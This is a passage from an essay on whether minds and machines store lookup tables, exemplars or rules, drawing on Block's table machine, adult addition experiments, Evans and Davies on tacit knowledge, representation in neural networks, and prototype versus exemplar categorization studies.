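McDermott accepts, for the sake of argument, that the table could exist, and asks where it would come from. He thinks that if a team of writers imagined all the conversations in advance, the judge is in effect talking to the writers after a delay. The machine is then not a fair candidate, and its success shows nothing about what an unintelligent machine can do.

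There is another way to make the table. Suppose, as many cognitive scientists do, that a computer program could accurately model a person's thinking, whether or not it would have conscious experiences. This program reads a message, updates the beliefs it models, replies, and repeats. Programmers often speed up such a loop by writing out several rounds in full, a technique called loop unrolling. Since the test lasts an hour, they could write out every round. They could then add a separate branch for each message the judge might type and work out the program's reply on that branch in advance. This would eventually leave only Block's table, a vast collection of instructions specifying which reply the machine should type after each possible sequence of messages from the judge.

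The same method works on a small scale. A programmer can take a program that adds by counting, run it once on each of the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and save the answers. A new program built from those answers contains rules such as "if the question is 3 + 2, answer 5" and never counts.

Each of these changes is mechanical, and none affects what the program would say. McDermott finds no plausible step at which an intelligent program would become unintelligent, so he concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table does too. He also thinks people are misled by picturing a clerk who looks up answers he doesn't understand. The whole table corresponds to the person, and a person doesn't know what signals pass between the parts of her brain either.

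The weakness in this argument is that small steps can add up to a large difference. The counting program and its table of 81 sums give the same answers, but only the program counts when someone asks it a question. A defender of Block can say that the thinking took place while the programmers were making the table, not during the test. McDermott does show that a table need not be trivial, since it may contain everything that a very clever program would have said. The table carries the program's information in a different format, and the two sides disagree about whether intelligence depends on the format.

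In 2005 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine is not intelligent, but argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. The machine is like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The suitor's words are not his own, and the machine likewise gives only answers that somebody supplied in advance. Ben-Yami concludes that the example actually supports a form of behaviourism.

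This works only if "behaviour" includes where the words came from, which a judge with only a transcript could not see. Ben-Yami may well be right that we ordinarily judge behaviour in this broader way. But someone inferring a stored structure from a record of questions and answers has only the narrower kind of behaviour as evidence.

McDermott also notices that the table would need to store delays. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, a person will take longer over the second problem, so the machine must too, and each entry has to include the time at which to type each character. Response times therefore cannot prove that there is no table. But outside thought experiments nobody has a reason to store delays, so when response times follow the steps of a calculation, the calculation is usually the better explanation.

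### How adults add 3 and 2

A lookup table is a serious possibility for simple addition. There are only 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, children practise them for years, and most adults say that they just remember the answers. Psychologists want to know what adults do with these small sums, which they have met thousands of times. A test like 13 × 12 is not much use here, because adults can certainly add numbers they have never added before.

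In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed people as they added single digits. The response times of six- and seven-year-olds rose by about 400 milliseconds for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if the children started from the larger number and counted up. Adults' times rose by only about 20 milliseconds per unit, which is far too fast for silent counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults retrieve the answer about 95 per cent of the time and count at a child's speed on the rest, which would give an average slope of 5 per cent of 400, or 20 milliseconds per unit.

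Their explanation shows that an average is hard to interpret, because a steady increase of 20 milliseconds could come from very fast counting on every trial or from slow counting on one trial in twenty.

From the late 1970s most researchers assumed that adults retrieve small sums from a network of memorised facts. On this view the table is a cache of results that children first work out by counting. After working out 3 + 2 enough times, they remember the answer. But a table alone doesn't explain why 3 + 4 takes longer than 1 + 2, so retrieval theorists also had to explain how people find an entry.

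The network interference model, which Jamie Campbell developed in the 1990s, does this through competition. When someone sees 3 + 4, all the facts in the network become active to some extent, especially those that share a number with it, such as 3 + 5, and those with a similar answer. The facts inhibit each other until one reaches a threshold. Larger sums take longer because larger numbers seem more alike, so their facts compete more strongly. In the model, the similarity of two answers is the natural logarithm of L/(L − S), where L is the larger and S the smaller. This gives 1.61 for 4 and 5, and 2.20 for 8 and 9.

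Competition also explains why many mistakes are answers to nearby problems. Someone who says that 3 + 4 is 8 may have retrieved the answer to 3 + 5, but they may instead have counted one step too many, so the mistake doesn't by itself show retrieval. Confusions between operations are harder to explain by counting. People are slow to reject 3 + 4 = 12, as we would expect if the numbers 3 and 4 bring their product to mind. A small slip in counting from 3 would not lead to 12.

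### Counting too fast to notice

Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot revived the counting theory in 2013. They analysed the response times of 92 adults who had each solved the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. When the two numbers were different, response times rose by 20 milliseconds for each unit in the sum. For ties, such as 3 + 3, they rose by only 11 milliseconds. The rise per unit was 26 milliseconds for people with a small working memory and 8 for those with a large one. Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed that people retrieve the ties but solve the other small sums by rapid, unconscious counting. Chen and Campbell describe this work in a critical review, *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (2017).

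Kim Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet followed this up in 2016 by testing 90 adults on all 81 single-digit sums. They concentrated on 51 people who said they nearly always remembered the answers to small sums. Even in this group, response times for adding two unequal numbers up to 4 rose by 46 milliseconds per unit, compared with 8 for equal numbers. They found no significant rise for problems with answers from 7 to 10 that included a number above 4 but no 1.

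In their model, a person adding 3 + 2 represents the 3 as three tokens in working memory, rather like three dots, and matches them one after another to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in a memorised list. She then represents the 2 as two tokens and matches them to the next two numbers, which brings her to 5. Each match takes a few tens of milliseconds, so she is aware only of the answer and believes she remembered it. The method works only when neither number being added is larger than 4, because people cannot hold more than about four tokens in attention at once.

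If this is right, her report that she "just knew" is wrong, and she has stored a list of numbers and a way of moving along it rather than the answer. Barrouillet and Thevenot's best evidence is that the slope closely matches the number of steps, and that the match seems to disappear where, under the model, counting must stop.

Chen and Campbell challenge both parts of this evidence using the same data. Under the counting model, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long because both require five steps. But the 51 people who reported remembering took 795 milliseconds on 1 + 4 and 843 on 2 + 3. The supposed boundary at 4 also looks doubtful. When problems containing a 1 are left out, the times rise almost linearly, by about 45 milliseconds per unit, from sums of 5 to sums of 8, which include 2 + 5 and 2 + 6. The times drop only for sums of 9 and 10. Sums of 10 are known to be unusually easy to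 remember, and Chen and Campbell suggest that sums of 9 may benefit from being close to 10.

They also suspect that some slow, deliberate calculation got into the data. Participants solved every problem six times before anyone asked how they had done it. Someone who worked out an answer at first might have remembered it by the end, in which case all her earlier trials would have counted as retrieval. The 51 participants averaged 821 milliseconds on the very small sums, compared with 716 in the 2013 study and 729 in a sample of Canadian adults. Groen and Parkman likewise explained the slope by a few slow trials. Deliberate calculation would also explain the effect of working memory, since it depends on working memory.

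Chen and Campbell then ran the network interference model on the 12 problems with unequal numbers up to 4. Its predictions correlated at 0.964 with the observed times, so a retrieval model can produce the pattern that had seemed to require counting. But the size of the sum alone correlates at 0.945 with the same times, so the fit gives little reason to prefer retrieval. The model also failed to predict that problems with a 1 would be especially quick, a fact that Chen and Campbell use against the counting model. They say that a further assumption could fix this, but a defender of the counting model could say the same.

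### Practising one sum and testing another

A better test uses the independence of the entries in a table. If people count, practising 4 + 3 should also make them faster at 3 + 2, because both use the same procedure. If they retrieve, practising 4 + 3 should strengthen that entry without affecting 3 + 2.

Campbell and his colleagues have run this experiment many times. Practice on one set of small sums did not speed up others, even among problems of the form n + 1, where one step of counting would be enough. People did get faster at the n + 1 problems they repeated, so there was room for improvement. The method can detect a shared procedure when there is one. Practising some problems of the form n + 0 made people faster at others, as it should if they follow the rule that adding zero changes nothing. Practice also carried over in an invented task where people add numbers to letters (B + 5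 = G) by counting through the alphabet.

Both theories predict the gradual rise in response times, so that finding does little to decide between them. The failure of practice to carry over is expected if people use a table and surprising if they count, so it is the strongest evidence in this dispute that adults have stored the answers. Thevenot and colleagues replied in 2016 that the test is doubtful because practice also fails to carry over on n + 1 problems, which people are known to solve by a rule. Their reply assumes part of what is in dispute, and it doesn't explain why the test works for zero and for letters. A better defence of counting might be that people have already practised the steps between 1 and 4 so much that only something else, such as recognising a particular pair of digits, can still improve.

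Thevenot and Barrouillet replied to Chen and Campbell in 2020, still defending automated counting. Romain Mathieu and colleagues had found in 2016 that people add faster when the second number appears on the right of the screen and subtract faster when it appears on the left, as if they were moving along a number line. In 2021 Campbell, Chen and Maham Azhar repeated the experiment twice, with 74 people each time, and did not find these opposite effects.

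The evidence on practice makes a table more likely than fast counting for sums such as 3 + 2, but the table's entries would have to compete with one another to explain the differences in response time. This evidence doesn't show that adults use a table for all the sums they learned at school. The same person may answer 6 + 0 by a rule, remember 3 + 2, and work out 8 + 6 by adding 2 to make 10 and then adding the remaining 4. Uittenhove and colleagues' participants reported working out the answer on about 22 per cent of problems with a sum of 7, even after six rounds of practice.

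## What would make it true that a structure is stored

Practising 4 + 3 did not make people faster at 3 + 2, which suggests that adults store the two answers separately. This inference assumes that separately stored answers depend on different states, so something can change one answer without changing the other. Philosophers of language worked out this idea while arguing about whether speakers have the rules of grammar in their heads.

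### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences, one modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The boys in one Danish school learn English from the Latin-based system, the boys in another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys. But for Quine a rule guides someone only if he knows the rule and can state it, so each system guides only the boys who learned it. Neither system guides native English speakers, though their speech also fits both.

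Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers have one particular system of rules in mind, although they cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker unconsciously follows one system rather than another that allows the same sentences. Suppose that one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine thought linguists could not find out which division is right by asking native speakers, because the linguists do not yet know what would make either answer true. The evidence would have to come from other things speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some inferences and rejecting others.

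Johnson and Lepore point out in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* that this challenge can mean two things. If Quine was asking whether there could be such evidence, the answer is clearly yes, since we can imagine speakers who write out one particular grammar under hypnosis. If he was asking whether there is any, which they think is closer to what he meant, the question is much harder. Most philosophers think that Chomsky answered Quine, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky did not.

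Exemplar theorists need something like Chomsky's middle position. They say that stored examples guide a learner's choices without her being aware of consulting them, so they cannot accept Quine's requirement that she be able to state what guides her. But they still have to answer his question about evidence.

### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans offered an answer using a very small language. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 possible sentences. If a stands for John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

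One theory of this language is a list of 100 entries, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21 entries, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for the rule that combines them. The rule makes a sentence true if the thing named has the property that the predicate expresses. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both.

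Evans proposed that the theories differ in the causes they give for her understanding. If the list theory is right, she has 100 separate states, and each explains how she understands one sentence. If the word-by-word theory is right, she has one state for each word. Two of these states together explain how she understands a sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences. She should therefore learn and forget differently under the two theories, and also revise differently when she finds out that a word means something else.

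| What happens | Speaker with a list | Speaker with an entry for each word |
|---|---|---|
| She learns ten sentences that together contain every word | She understands those ten | She understands all 100 |
| She loses one entry | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences |
| She learns from one sentence that a stands for Tom, not John | One sentence changes its meaning for her | Ten sentences change their meaning for her |

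Evans did not think that these states were beliefs. A rat that avoids a food after it has been sick seems to believe that the food is poisonous, but it can use this "belief" only to avoid the food. A person who believes the food is poisonous might also warn her family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or poison an enemy. The state that explains how a speaker understands the name *a* is like the rat's because its only use is to help her understand sentences that contain *a*. Evans called such states tacit knowledge, by which he meant dispositions with a physical cause. Similarly, an exemplar theorist can say that records guide a learner's choices without saying that the learner has beliefs about those records.

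Evidence from forgetting could be very strong. Suppose that a speaker has a stroke and loses exactly ten of her 100 sentences, and that all ten contain the name a. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and only 20 of them give ten sentences that all share a word. If she had a list and the stroke removed entries at random, the chance of losing ten sentences that share a word would be about one in 870 billion.

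But if her brain kept the ten sentences about John close together, a small stroke could remove them all even though each had its own entry. Evidence from learning can mislead too. A speaker who learns a new name might immediately work out ten sentences containing it and add them all to her list, and she would then seem to have an entry for each word. Johnson and Lepore mention that the philosopher Martin Davies devised a thought experiment to show that such evidence could mislead.

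Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle whether a structure is stored. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, objected that scientists would use the patterns of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. He has a point, since a brain scan does not by itself show where one state ends and the next begins.

### What the causes leave open

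Wright agreed that such evidence would be significant, but he doubted that it would favour the word-by-word theory. Suppose speakers do lose sentences ten at a time. Someone could keep the list as the theory of what the sentences mean and add a separate claim that a single brain state helps produce the understanding of every sentence containing "a". The evidence would support that causal claim, but it wouldn't show that the state has the content "a stands for John".

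The same gap exists for exemplars. If researchers found a brain state whose loss changed a learner's answers to both 110 and 101, they would have shown that the two answers share a cause. They would still need evidence that this cause was a record of 110.

Wright also noticed that the word-by-word theory has 21 entries, while Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. Evans says that she tacitly knows what a name stands for if she is disposed to judge correctly what would make a sentence containing it true, provided she also knows the predicate. He defines knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the names taken as known. A speaker who has all 20 dispositions can already combine the words, so the combining rule adds nothing to what she can do. Yet the theory needs that rule to give the meaning of any sentence. Wright was also uneasy that each definition depends on the other, although he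 accepted that we ordinarily think of understanding words in roughly this way.

Davies discussed the missing state in a 1987 article whose title asks whether a five per cent difference can matter. A third theory of the language has only 20 entries because it puts the combining rule into each predicate, as in "F with a name is true if the thing named is bald". The difference could matter to a speaker, because if she has a separate state for combining words, she could lose it and no longer understand any sentence, while still knowing what every name stands for. If the rule is part of each predicate, no single loss would have this effect.

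Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way, a theorist could first write a program that uses what a pigeon can sense to work out which way it should fly. Scientists would then try to show how the bird embodies the program. This explanation wouldn't require the pigeon to know the program, or the program's parts to match the bird's brain states one to one. Wright thought theories of meaning could explain speakers in a similar way.

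This contrasts with an argument the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1968. Johnson and Lepore report that Fodor held that if the best simulation of an organism works by going through certain steps, the organism tacitly knows those steps. They object that infinitely many procedures could produce the same behaviour, so he needs to say what makes a simulation the best. Wright avoids this claim about knowledge, but he faces a similar difficulty with the word "embody", which he admits urgently needs clarifying. If any translation between a program and a brain were enough for the brain to embody the program, Anderson's theorem would imply that a speaker who embodied one program also embodied very different ones that preserve the same distinctions. Saying that she embodied a particular program would then tell us little about how she stores anything.

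### A common cause

In 1990 Davies turned Evans's idea into a test for neural networks. Budding (2025) illustrates it in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. The network completes several sentences about the Eiffel Tower, all with "Paris". Davies would ask whether one component of the network helps to produce all these answers. If it does, he calls the process causally systematic with respect to that pattern, and says that the network may have tacit knowledge of the corresponding rule. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, it has no such component.

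A researcher can look for a shared component by intervening, that is, by changing an internal state directly and observing what happens. Changing a shared component should alter all the answers about the Eiffel Tower but none about the Brandenburg Gate. In a network that had memorised the sentences, each change would affect only one answer. Budding takes this as a reply to Quine, because two networks that behave identically could respond differently to the intervention.

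Davies set two further conditions. The network's inputs and outputs must mean something, and inputs with a shared meaning must also share a physical property that activates the shared component. He thought that many networks fail the second condition because they use distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern across many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Davies saw no guarantee that the same component would process both patterns if they had no identical property in common.

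Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objected that Davies's test groups distributed networks with lookup tables. That grouping does seem wrong. If damage weakens one connection in a distributed network that has learned Evans's 100 sentences, the network may become slightly less reliable on all 100, whereas a damaged list would lose one sentence outright. The network may also handle sentences it was not trained on, which a bare table cannot do.

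Schröder proposed a different version of the test, which allows one underlying state to support many dispositions. He also suggested that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having any effects of its own. This allows for distributed networks, but if a rule has no effects of its own, no injury will remove just that rule, so evidence from forgetting cannot show that the network has it.

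Budding relaxes Davies's condition to deal with this difficulty. Inputs with similar meanings need only produce similar patterns, not patterns with an identical part. Distributed networks can meet this weaker condition, but researchers have to intervene on each network to find out whether it does. The results may not be clear-cut, because the same units can take part in several decisions, and changing what a network produces for one landmark may also affect others.

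The test also gives a surprising result for the learner in Ashby and Rosedahl's model, who has summed strengths in her links and no separate records. Here she is beside a learner with records and a learner with a bare table:

| What she has | A correct answer to 111 in training changes her later answers to | Losing one stored element changes her answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | All eight items | All eight items |
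| Summed strengths | All eight items | One item |
| A bare table | 111 only | One item |

Evidence from learning would put the learner who has summed strengths in the same group as the learner who has records, but evidence from forgetting would put her with the learner who has a table. This is because the examples combine while she is learning, and by the time she answers, each item has its own pair of links. Evans's kinds of evidence can therefore disagree, and a researcher who had only one kind could easily put this learner in the wrong group.

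### Patterns without hidden parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a state of mind could be real without matching any separate part of the brain. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he considered pictures in which 900 dots form a row of black and white squares, with some dots the wrong colour. Giving the colour of every dot takes 900 binary digits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the row of squares and list the exceptions. Each exception takes ten binary digits to locate, so the list needs only 90. Dennett counted a pattern as real if it makes a shorter description possible, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

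Dennett thought that beliefs were patterns in what people do. If someone believes that her sister's plane lands at three, we can predict that she will be at the airport by then. A physicist could not calculate this from the particles in her body. Anyone who refused to talk about beliefs would lose the ability to make such predictions, and the observer does not decide whether the predictions succeed. He compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are useful in physics although nobody could take one out of an object and look at it.

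Dennett's view has an advantage over one that requires beliefs to be separate inner causes. According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon held that people ordinarily think of beliefs as "functionally discrete" states with causal roles. If they are right, and the brain is a distributed network without such states, then it seems that nobody believes anything. Dennett can say that people would still predict one another as well as before, so beliefs would be just as real.

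An as-if modeller could defend exemplars in a similar way. For the sixteen shapes described earlier, the generalized context model uses five free parameters and the list of training items to describe sixteen proportions of "A" answers. If the fit is good, the choices have the pattern that the model describes, and the as-if modeller could argue that nothing more is needed.

But the summed-strength model describes exactly the same pattern in the choices, so if describing the pattern were enough to make a model's structure real, the learner would both have separate records and not have them. A defender of this view could avoid the contradiction by saying that "she has records" only means that her choices follow this pattern, but the phrase would then no longer be a claim about memory. The same reply applies to Block's machine, which produces an intelligent speaker's pattern of conversation from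 a table.

Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to show that either was wrong. This may be tolerable for beliefs, because saying that a friend believes it is raining makes no claim about how the friend's brain stores the information. It is much less tolerable for a theory of memory, because a learner with records and a learner with links would make different mistakes after an injury. A defender of Dennett could reply that the patterns in injuries and brain recordings should count too. That is reasonable, but it requires the kinds of evidence that Evans wanted.

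Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, took a position between these two, arguing that knowledge is a real state of the system, not just an observer's interpretation. He proposed robustness as the mark of what is real, but denied that there is any simple way to get from what a system knows to how it uses that knowledge. On this view, a researcher could be right that a learner carries information about the examples without knowing what format that information takes.

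### Information that a system uses

Dennett also considered what goes on inside a system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes him as writing in 1978 that the content of an information-bearing state must be "a function of its function in the system". Several recent accounts of neural networks develop this idea by examining whether an internal state carries information about something and whether the system uses the state because of that information.

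Carrying information is not enough by itself. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, such relations are everywhere in the physical world and require no mind. Yetman therefore gives four conditions, which are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system S to represent a feature z:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
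- **Exploitability:** S can make use of that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- **Role:** R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The information here is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Suppose that half of all learners saw 110 in category A and the rest never saw it. If a state is always on in the learners who saw it and always off in the others, it carries one bit of information about whether a learner saw 110. If the state is equally likely to be on in both groups, it carries none.

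Yetman explains the other conditions with a map of Toronto. A person can exploit the map's information if she can find her way with it, but not if she can only mop up spilled milk with it. Her behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, such as a different starting point. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it does not represent the ink for her, because her use of the map has nothing to do with ink.

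Yetman thinks behaviour alone cannot show that the conditions hold. In one example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she collects them, she may have used a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or taken every right turn and been lucky with the layout of the streets. If she fails, she may still have a good map and have met a closed road.

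Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a pattern of activity in a network represents a property of the network's inputs. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. She describes these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

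The idea of misrepresentation is meant to help explain mistakes. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that some activity inside BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test whether a network uses information such as a word's part of speech, a researcher would remove that information from the activity, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the network did worse. This is difficult because the same activity can carry information about several properties.

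Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who keeps to them, and an accurate map will mislead a driver who holds it the wrong way round. So the accuracy of a representation does not always explain whether its user succeeds. But Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and she says that it usually makes performance worse. Her criterion is worth keeping, because it is hard to see how a state could stand for something if it could not be wrong.

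### A record, a sum and a table

We can apply the two accounts to the learner with separate records, the one with summed strengths and the one with a bare table. Harding's criteria need a slight adjustment, because she wrote them for activity that an input produces, whereas a memory exists even without an input. The feature to consider is whether the learner saw 110 as a member of category A.

A separate record of 110 fits both accounts well. It carries the information, the learner uses it to answer many different items, and removing it changes those answers. It can also be wrong, for example if she misread 010 as 110 during training.

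The summed strengths are harder to classify. After one correct answer to each training item, the link from the unit for 110 to the answer A has a strength of 1.24. But a learner who never saw 110 could reach the same strength by answering 111 correctly six times and 011 once, because 6 × 0.2 + 0.04 is also 1.24. The strength therefore gives some information about whether a learner saw 110, but not enough to be certain.

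All eight links to A together do settle whether she saw 110, since the earlier recipe uses them to work out her training items. A simple probe could learn that recipe from many learners with different training, and Yetman treats the success of a suitably simple probe as evidence that a network could exploit the information too. But this learner answers by comparing two strengths, and no part of her combines all eight links, so she cannot use the fact that she saw 110 even though a researcher can read it off. In this case, Yetman's conditions on behaviour and role therefore do more than the condition on exploitability to rule out that she stores 110.

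A shift of attention shows the difference between separate records and links. Suppose two learners with separate records have these two training histories, and both start to attend only to the third feature, so that items count as identical if they match on it and as completely different if they do not. The learner who saw 110 now has an A total of 1 for that item, from her record of it. The learner who saw only 111 and 011 has a total of 0. Two learners with links would still have 1.24 each. It is better to say that the links represent how strongly past experience favours A for items like 110. Described that way, they satisfy both accounts, and they could also misrepresent this, for example if a chance release of dopamine strengthened one of them.

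A bare table causes the most trouble for Yetman, who contrasts lookup tables with representations. The entry "110: A" carries information, and the learner uses it when she sees 110. Whether it enables robust behaviour depends, as Yetman accepts, on the task and the environment. The table works every time if she only ever has to classify the six items she learned, but it fails if she has to classify new ones. The same table might therefore count as a representation for one purpose and not for another. Even if it failed Yetman's conditions, that would not rule it out as a representation, since Yetman does not say that they are necessary.

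On a plain reading, a memorised multiplication table meets Harding's criteria. A child who has memorised 7 × 8 as 54, for example, has an entry that she uses and that is wrong. But Harding's test for information requires a probe to succeed on inputs it was not trained on. If each of the child's 144 entries has its own unit, a probe trained on 100 of them will learn nothing about the other 44. The table would then fail the test, although every entry is in the child's memory.

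Yetman also considers tables that do not need an exact match. A translation program might store the French word for "kitten" with the pairs of letters that "kitten" contains. If it is given "kitty", which shares three of those pairs, it can produce the same translation. Yetman counts this as representation, because the program compares the new word with stored features. Exemplar models work in much the same way. A learner could keep the same six labelled items and use them as a lookup table, by requiring an exact match, or as exemplars, by adding up similarities. She would have stored the same thing either way, but only the second use would help her with 101.

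## Experiments on people: choices, memory and brain activity

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to find out whether people who learn a category store the individual items or only a summary of them. At first their only evidence was the choices people made, but later they also tested patients with impaired memory and scanned people's brains.

### Dot patterns and nine shapes

Stored examples alone could explain Posner and Keele's finding that people classify an unseen original dot pattern better than new distortions of it. Suppose a learner has stored six items with six features each (100000, 010000, 001000 and so on), and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. The unseen prototype, 000000, differs from each stored item on one feature, so its summed similarity is 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. A training item matches its own record exactly and differs from the other five on two features,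 which gives 1 + 5 × 0.04, also 1.2. A new distortion such as 110000 gets only 0.43. The exemplar model therefore predicts that the learner will classify the prototype about as easily as the items she studied, and more easily than new distortions. Since exemplar and prototype theories both predict what Posner and Keele found, the result supports only the first of the three claims, that a model predicts the learner's choices.

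Medin and Schaffer designed the arrangement of nine shapes described earlier, five in category A and four in B, so that the theories would make different predictions. Shapes A1 (1110) and A2 (1010) differ only in size. The most common value of every feature in category A is 1, so A1 has three typical features and A2 has two. A prototype model therefore predicts that A1 is easier than A2, unless it gives size no weight, in which case it predicts a tie.

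The exemplar model usually predicts the opposite, that people will find A2 easier than A1. A2 differs in only one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, while A1 differs in only one feature from one other member of A and two members of B. With mismatch values of 0.2, the model gives the right answer 92 per cent of the time for A2 and 76 per cent for A1. Medin and Schaffer found that people made fewer errors on A2.

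This result is better evidence than a close fit, because the prototype model can't predict it with any choice of weights. It bears on the second claim, about information, because people who find A2 easier must have kept something about how features go together in particular shapes, which a list of typical features leaves out. But a learner who stored summed link strengths would also do better on A2, so the result doesn't show what format the information is stored in.

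### Early and late in learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that such experiments favour exemplars. The categories are small and hard to tell apart, and learners see the same few items again and again, so they may memorise them. Psychologists also usually fit their models at the end of training, when learners have had the most time to memorise.

Smith and Minda therefore followed people throughout learning. Students sorted 14 nonsense words into two groups of seven. In one version, each group had a prototype (such as *gafuzi* or *wysero*), five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five letters with the other group's prototype. For example, *wysezo* would belong with *gafuzi*. No prototype model can sort all of these words correctly. If it gives the fifth letter enough weight to put *wysezo* in the correct group, it misplaces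 *gafuri*, which also belongs with *gafuzi*.

They fitted both models to each student separately, in blocks of 56 trials, because averaging over students had hidden the prototype model's good fit to many individuals. Their measure of misfit was the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed choices, so smaller numbers are better. In the second experiment, which ran for 560 trials, the results for the groups with exceptions were:

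| Part of training | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| First three blocks | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Last three blocks | 0.65 | 0.30 |

For groups without exceptions, the exemplar model also did better late in this experiment (0.20 against 0.43), but the prototype model had no significant early lead. In the first experiment, the prototype model had led early with both kinds of group. Smith and Minda concluded that people begin with prototypes and move on to memorised exemplars. They also simulated 500 learners of each kind. The prototype model's early lead among real students was about as large as its lead among simulated learners who used only prototypes.

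However, every simulated exemplar learner followed the basic exemplar model, in which people choose a category in proportion to its summed similarity. In 2000 Nosofsky and Johansen argued that this was the weak point. Real people often choose more consistently than that, and a further parameter, γ, allows for it:

P(A) = S(A)^γ / [S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ]

When γ is 1, the formula is the basic model's. When γ is larger, the learner gives the stronger category's answer more often. If we code *gafuzi* as 000000 and *wysero* as 111111, and give every letter equal attention, an exemplar model predicts these rates of correct answers for words in the first group:

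| Word | Mismatch value 0.5, γ = 1 | Mismatch value 0.5, γ = 3 | Mismatch value 0.2, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 (prototype) | 84% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 100000 (typical) | 82% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 111101 (exception) | 42% | 27% | 94% |

The learner in the middle column has stored all 14 words, but her answers look like those of someone who compares words with a prototype, since she is nearly perfect on typical words and usually wrong about the exception. Her memory is too coarse to keep the exception apart from its many neighbours in the other group. As training sharpens her memory, the exception's exact match with its own stored record outweighs its similarity to those neighbours, and she gets it right. A change in sensitivity alone is enough to make her appear to move from prototypes to exemplars.

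Nosofsky and Johansen refitted the choices of 16 people from an earlier experiment by Smith, Minda and a colleague. Each of the two basic models had done better for eight people. With γ free to vary, the exemplar model did better for ten people and the prototype model for five, with one tie. Nosofsky and Johansen did not claim a strong advantage for the exemplar model, partly because γ was an extra parameter. Smith and Minda called γ "a prototype in exemplar clothing". Nosofsky and Johansen replied that the alternative was no simpler, because it involved two systems with six free parameters each, and which system a person was using was decided only after looking at that person's data.

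Both sides can describe the same course of learning, and so can other models. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reproduces the early errors on exceptions and the later recovery with a different model, though it aims to match only the general pattern, not exact numbers. The order in which knowledge appears may also be a poor guide to what a learner stores. In simulations of verb learning in *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) found that learners with a separate record for each verb and no general categories could seem to learn the categories first. Smith and Minda's evidence is therefore mainly about how well models predict behavior, rather than what learners store.

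### Memorised items or exemplars

In 2000 Smith and Minda examined 30 sets of results from Medin and Schaffer's arrangement of shapes. They argued that the exemplar model's advantage came largely from the training items, which people had seen many times and could have memorised. On this view, people classify most things with a prototype and keep a lookup table for familiar items. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that stored exemplars could explain the results without a prototype.

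The two accounts make different predictions about new items, which a lookup table has no entries for. If a learner uses exemplars, one unusual item can change her answers to similar items.

In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught people to sort cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers" with a rule that always worked: a builder has at least two of three listed features. After practice, people were slower and made more mistakes when a new animal closely resembled an old one from the other category, although the rule still gave the right answer. So they had kept information about particular animals, and it affected their choices even though they had little reason to use it.

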